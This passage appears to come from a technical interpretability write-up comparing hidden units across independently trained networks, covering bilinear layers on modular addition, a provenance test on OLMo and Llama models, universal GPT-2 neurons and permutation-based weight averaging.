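Counting parameters does not settle whether the SVHN model's function could uniquely determine its units. The bilinear layer has 128 inputs and 256 hidden units, and the whole model has ten outputs, so the symmetrized tensor has 82,560 independent entries and each unit has 264 free numbers. Above 312 units, infinitely many sets of units would compute the same function. The model's 256 units are below that limit, but far above the roughly 50 for which the uniqueness theorem for random weights applies.

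A second appendix uses five seeds to test the similarity measure on the task of finding the second-largest of four numbers. The layer has four inputs, four outputs and 32 hidden units, but its symmetrized tensor has only 40 independent entries. Each unit has ten free numbers, so with more than four units, infinitely many sets of units compute the same function. If the 32 units of two such runs matched, the function they compute could not explain the match.

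### Modular addition

Runs can also perform equally well while computing very different functions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer with 64 hidden units to compute the remainder of a + b after division by 113. The layer soon got every training example right, but its accuracy on other examples jumped from chance to perfect only later, a delay known as grokking. The layer kept reorganizing after the jump, and its Fourier frequencies settled only near the end of training. This experiment also followed a single run.

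The known solution gives each possible answer c the score

Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k runs over the frequencies that the network uses. Every term is largest when c is the right answer, so any selection from the 56 available frequencies gives perfect accuracy. With a single frequency, the best wrong answers score only 0.0015 less than the right one, so it pays to combine several.

A layer with 64 hidden units has at most 64 output directions. Each frequency needs two, one for the cosine of 2πkc/113 and one for the sine, so the layer can use at most 32 of the 56 frequencies.

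Studies of other architectures have found that the choice varies between seeds. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues analyzed a small transformer trained on the same task and found that it relied on five frequencies. Networks trained from other seeds used the same method with different frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended this to other mathematical groups. The networks shared a general algorithm, but which parts each one learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Neither study used bilinear MLPs. For bilinear layers with complex weights, the theorem by Yarotsky and colleagues similarly predicts a completely random order of frequencies.

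If two runs each used five of the 56 frequencies, chosen at random, they would share none about 61 percent of the time. The parts of the tensor that belong to different frequencies are perpendicular, so two runs with no shared frequency would have a tensor similarity of about zero, even though both answer every question correctly. If they shared one frequency and all five in each run were equally strong, the similarity would be about 0.2. Units for a frequency that only one run uses would have no match in the other run.

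Two runs could still have different units for a frequency that they share. Write θ for 2πk/113, and take a unit whose value projection is cos(θa + φ), whose gate projection is cos(θb + ψ), and whose output weight for answer c is cos(θc + φ + ψ). Multiplying the three cosines gives

¼ [cos θ(a + b − c) + cos(θ(a + b + c) + 2φ + 2ψ) + cos(θ(a − b + c) + 2φ) + cos(θ(b − a + c) + 2ψ)].

Only the first term is useful, and it doesn't depend on φ or ψ. If φ and ψ both increase by 60 degrees from one unit to the next across three such units, the other terms cancel, leaving ¾ cos θ(a + b − c). This holds for any starting values of φ and ψ, so a continuous family of layers computes the same function. These layers also have the same component norms, so weight decay penalizes them equally.

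Training on all pairs of numbers cannot favor one starting phase over another either. Adding a fixed number s to every a and every c renames the inputs and outputs without changing the task, but it shifts φ by θs. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, the renamed weights are as likely as the originals. Gradient descent and Adam both update a renamed coordinate exactly as they updated the old one. So 113 evenly spaced values of φ are equally likely, and the same argument applied to b and c covers ψ. Multiplying a, b and c by a common number similarly changes the frequencies, so each frequency is as likely as any other. Holding out some of the pairs, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did, breaks these symmetries, but only because of which pairs happen to be missing.

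For two sets of three units with the same frequency and random phases, the best one-to-one pairing has an average score of about 0.6, even though the tensor similarity is exactly 1. A layer with more units per frequency could spread them over more phases. The best pairing would then score higher, simply because some unit in the other run would have a nearby phase.

Modular addition is an unusually symmetric task, and language has no such renaming.

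### Gated language models

Zhu and colleagues wanted to detect whether one language model derives from another. Most of their tests check whether units at the same position in the two models resemble each other. Independent runs put their units in random order, so these tests detect no similarity even if the units would match well after reordering.

The exception is the test that checks whether the gate and value projections give the same pairing of hidden units. If two independent runs had learned many of the same units, those units would be paired the same way both times, and the test would wrongly indicate that the models were related.

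Zhu and colleagues did not find this when they applied the test to 141 pairs of independent models with the Llama 7B architecture. The test's output, which behaves like a p-value, was close to uniform between 0 and 1, as expected if the two pairings were unrelated. However, the models came from different developers, who had used different data.

A better comparison is between two models with the OLMo 7B architecture that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. The test gave these values:

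| Training tokens | Agreement of the two pairings (p-value) |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.81 |
| 1 billion | 0.44 |
| 10 billion | 0.34 |
| 18 billion | 0.03 |

We would expect this steady decline if units slowly began to match. But at least one of four random values would be this low about one time in ten, and Zhu and colleagues saw little difference between the checkpoints. We would like to see the value after a few hundred billion tokens.

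The absence of a clear signal is informative because the test is sensitive. Each MLP has about 11,000 hidden units. If one percent of them paired up consistently in all 32 layers and the rest paired up at random, combining the layers as Zhu and colleagues did for the Llama models would typically give a p-value around 10⁻⁸.

The share of matching units could be about twice what the test detects, because the test pairs units by signed cosine. Reversing the signs of both w and p leaves a SwiGLU unit's contribution unchanged, so two runs that learn the same unit should give it opposite value projections about half the time, and the test would miss those matches. It would also miss units that ended up in different layers, and units whose function is split among several units in the other model. Apart from these cases, it seems unlikely that more than a few percent of the units matched.

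This result doesn't show why the units differ. The two models probably learned different functions in each layer, even if their overall predictions were similar. Closer predictions don't necessarily mean shared units. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the original Llama's next-token predictions are closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's are. But CodeLlama was fine-tuned from Llama 2 and shares its units, while the original Llama was trained separately and does not.

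*ParGLU* (2026) also reports validation losses for smaller SwiGLU models with 30, 75 and 152 million parameters, with each size trained from three seeds on about a billion tokens. At every size, the best and worst losses differ by less than one percent. Models that perform this similarly can still compute different functions, as modular addition shows. No published work seems to have compared the functions of corresponding layers in gated language models like these and then scored their units pair by pair.

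### Neurons in other architectures

For ordinary networks, researchers have compared neurons across seeds for over a decade. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues found that separately trained image networks reliably learned some of the same features but not others. Groups of neurons often covered the same small subspace in both networks, while the individual neurons within a group pointed in different directions. Wang, Hu and colleagues followed up in 2018 with a method for matching groups of neurons, and found less agreement between corresponding convolutional layers than commonly expected.

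*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compares neurons across five training runs each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, whose MLPs apply GELU to a single projection and have no gate. Only about one to five percent of the neurons were universal, meaning that neurons in the other runs consistently responded to the same inputs. These neurons are easier to interpret than most, so studying them one by one may well be worthwhile even if the rest differ from run to run.

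It is hard to say what this share implies for gated layers. Whether a neuron counts as universal depends on how well its activations correlate with those of its best partner, whereas the test by Zhu and colleagues requires the gate and value projections to match the same partner. A pair of moderately similar units could pass the first test and fail the second.

A low share of matching units would also be weaker evidence that two runs learned different functions in a bilinear layer than in GPT-2, because more sets of units can produce the same function in a bilinear layer.

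Sparse autoencoders, which researchers train afterwards to re-express a network's activations, can be more consistent. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) found that about 70 percent of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had matches in every larger autoencoder. But all of these autoencoders were trained on fixed activations from the same two embedding models, and each was explicitly limited to a few latents per input, so this consistency does not come from the implicit bias of training the language model.

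### Networks that average well without matching units

Other research can give the impression that units match. In *Git Re-Basin* (2022), Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa reordered the hidden units of one trained network to fit those of another, then moved along the straight line between the two sets of weights. For some sufficiently wide image classifiers, the loss hardly rose along that line. Without the reordering, the average of two independently trained networks usually performs badly.

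Ito, Yamada and Kumagai examined the reason in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) and found that the best reordering of the hidden units barely reduces the distance between the two sets of weights. It mainly aligns the singular directions with the largest singular values, which most influence the function the network computes. The individual units can remain quite different.

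The linear network that copies two inputs shows how this can work. Suppose one run has units along the two axes and another has them rotated by 45 degrees, the largest possible difference between two such pairs after reordering and sign changes. Both networks copy their inputs perfectly. Averaging the weights of corresponding units gives two units of length 0.92, each 22.5 degrees from its counterpart in either run. The averaged network multiplies both inputs by 0.85 instead of 1, so its squared error is only about two percent of the target's squared norm.
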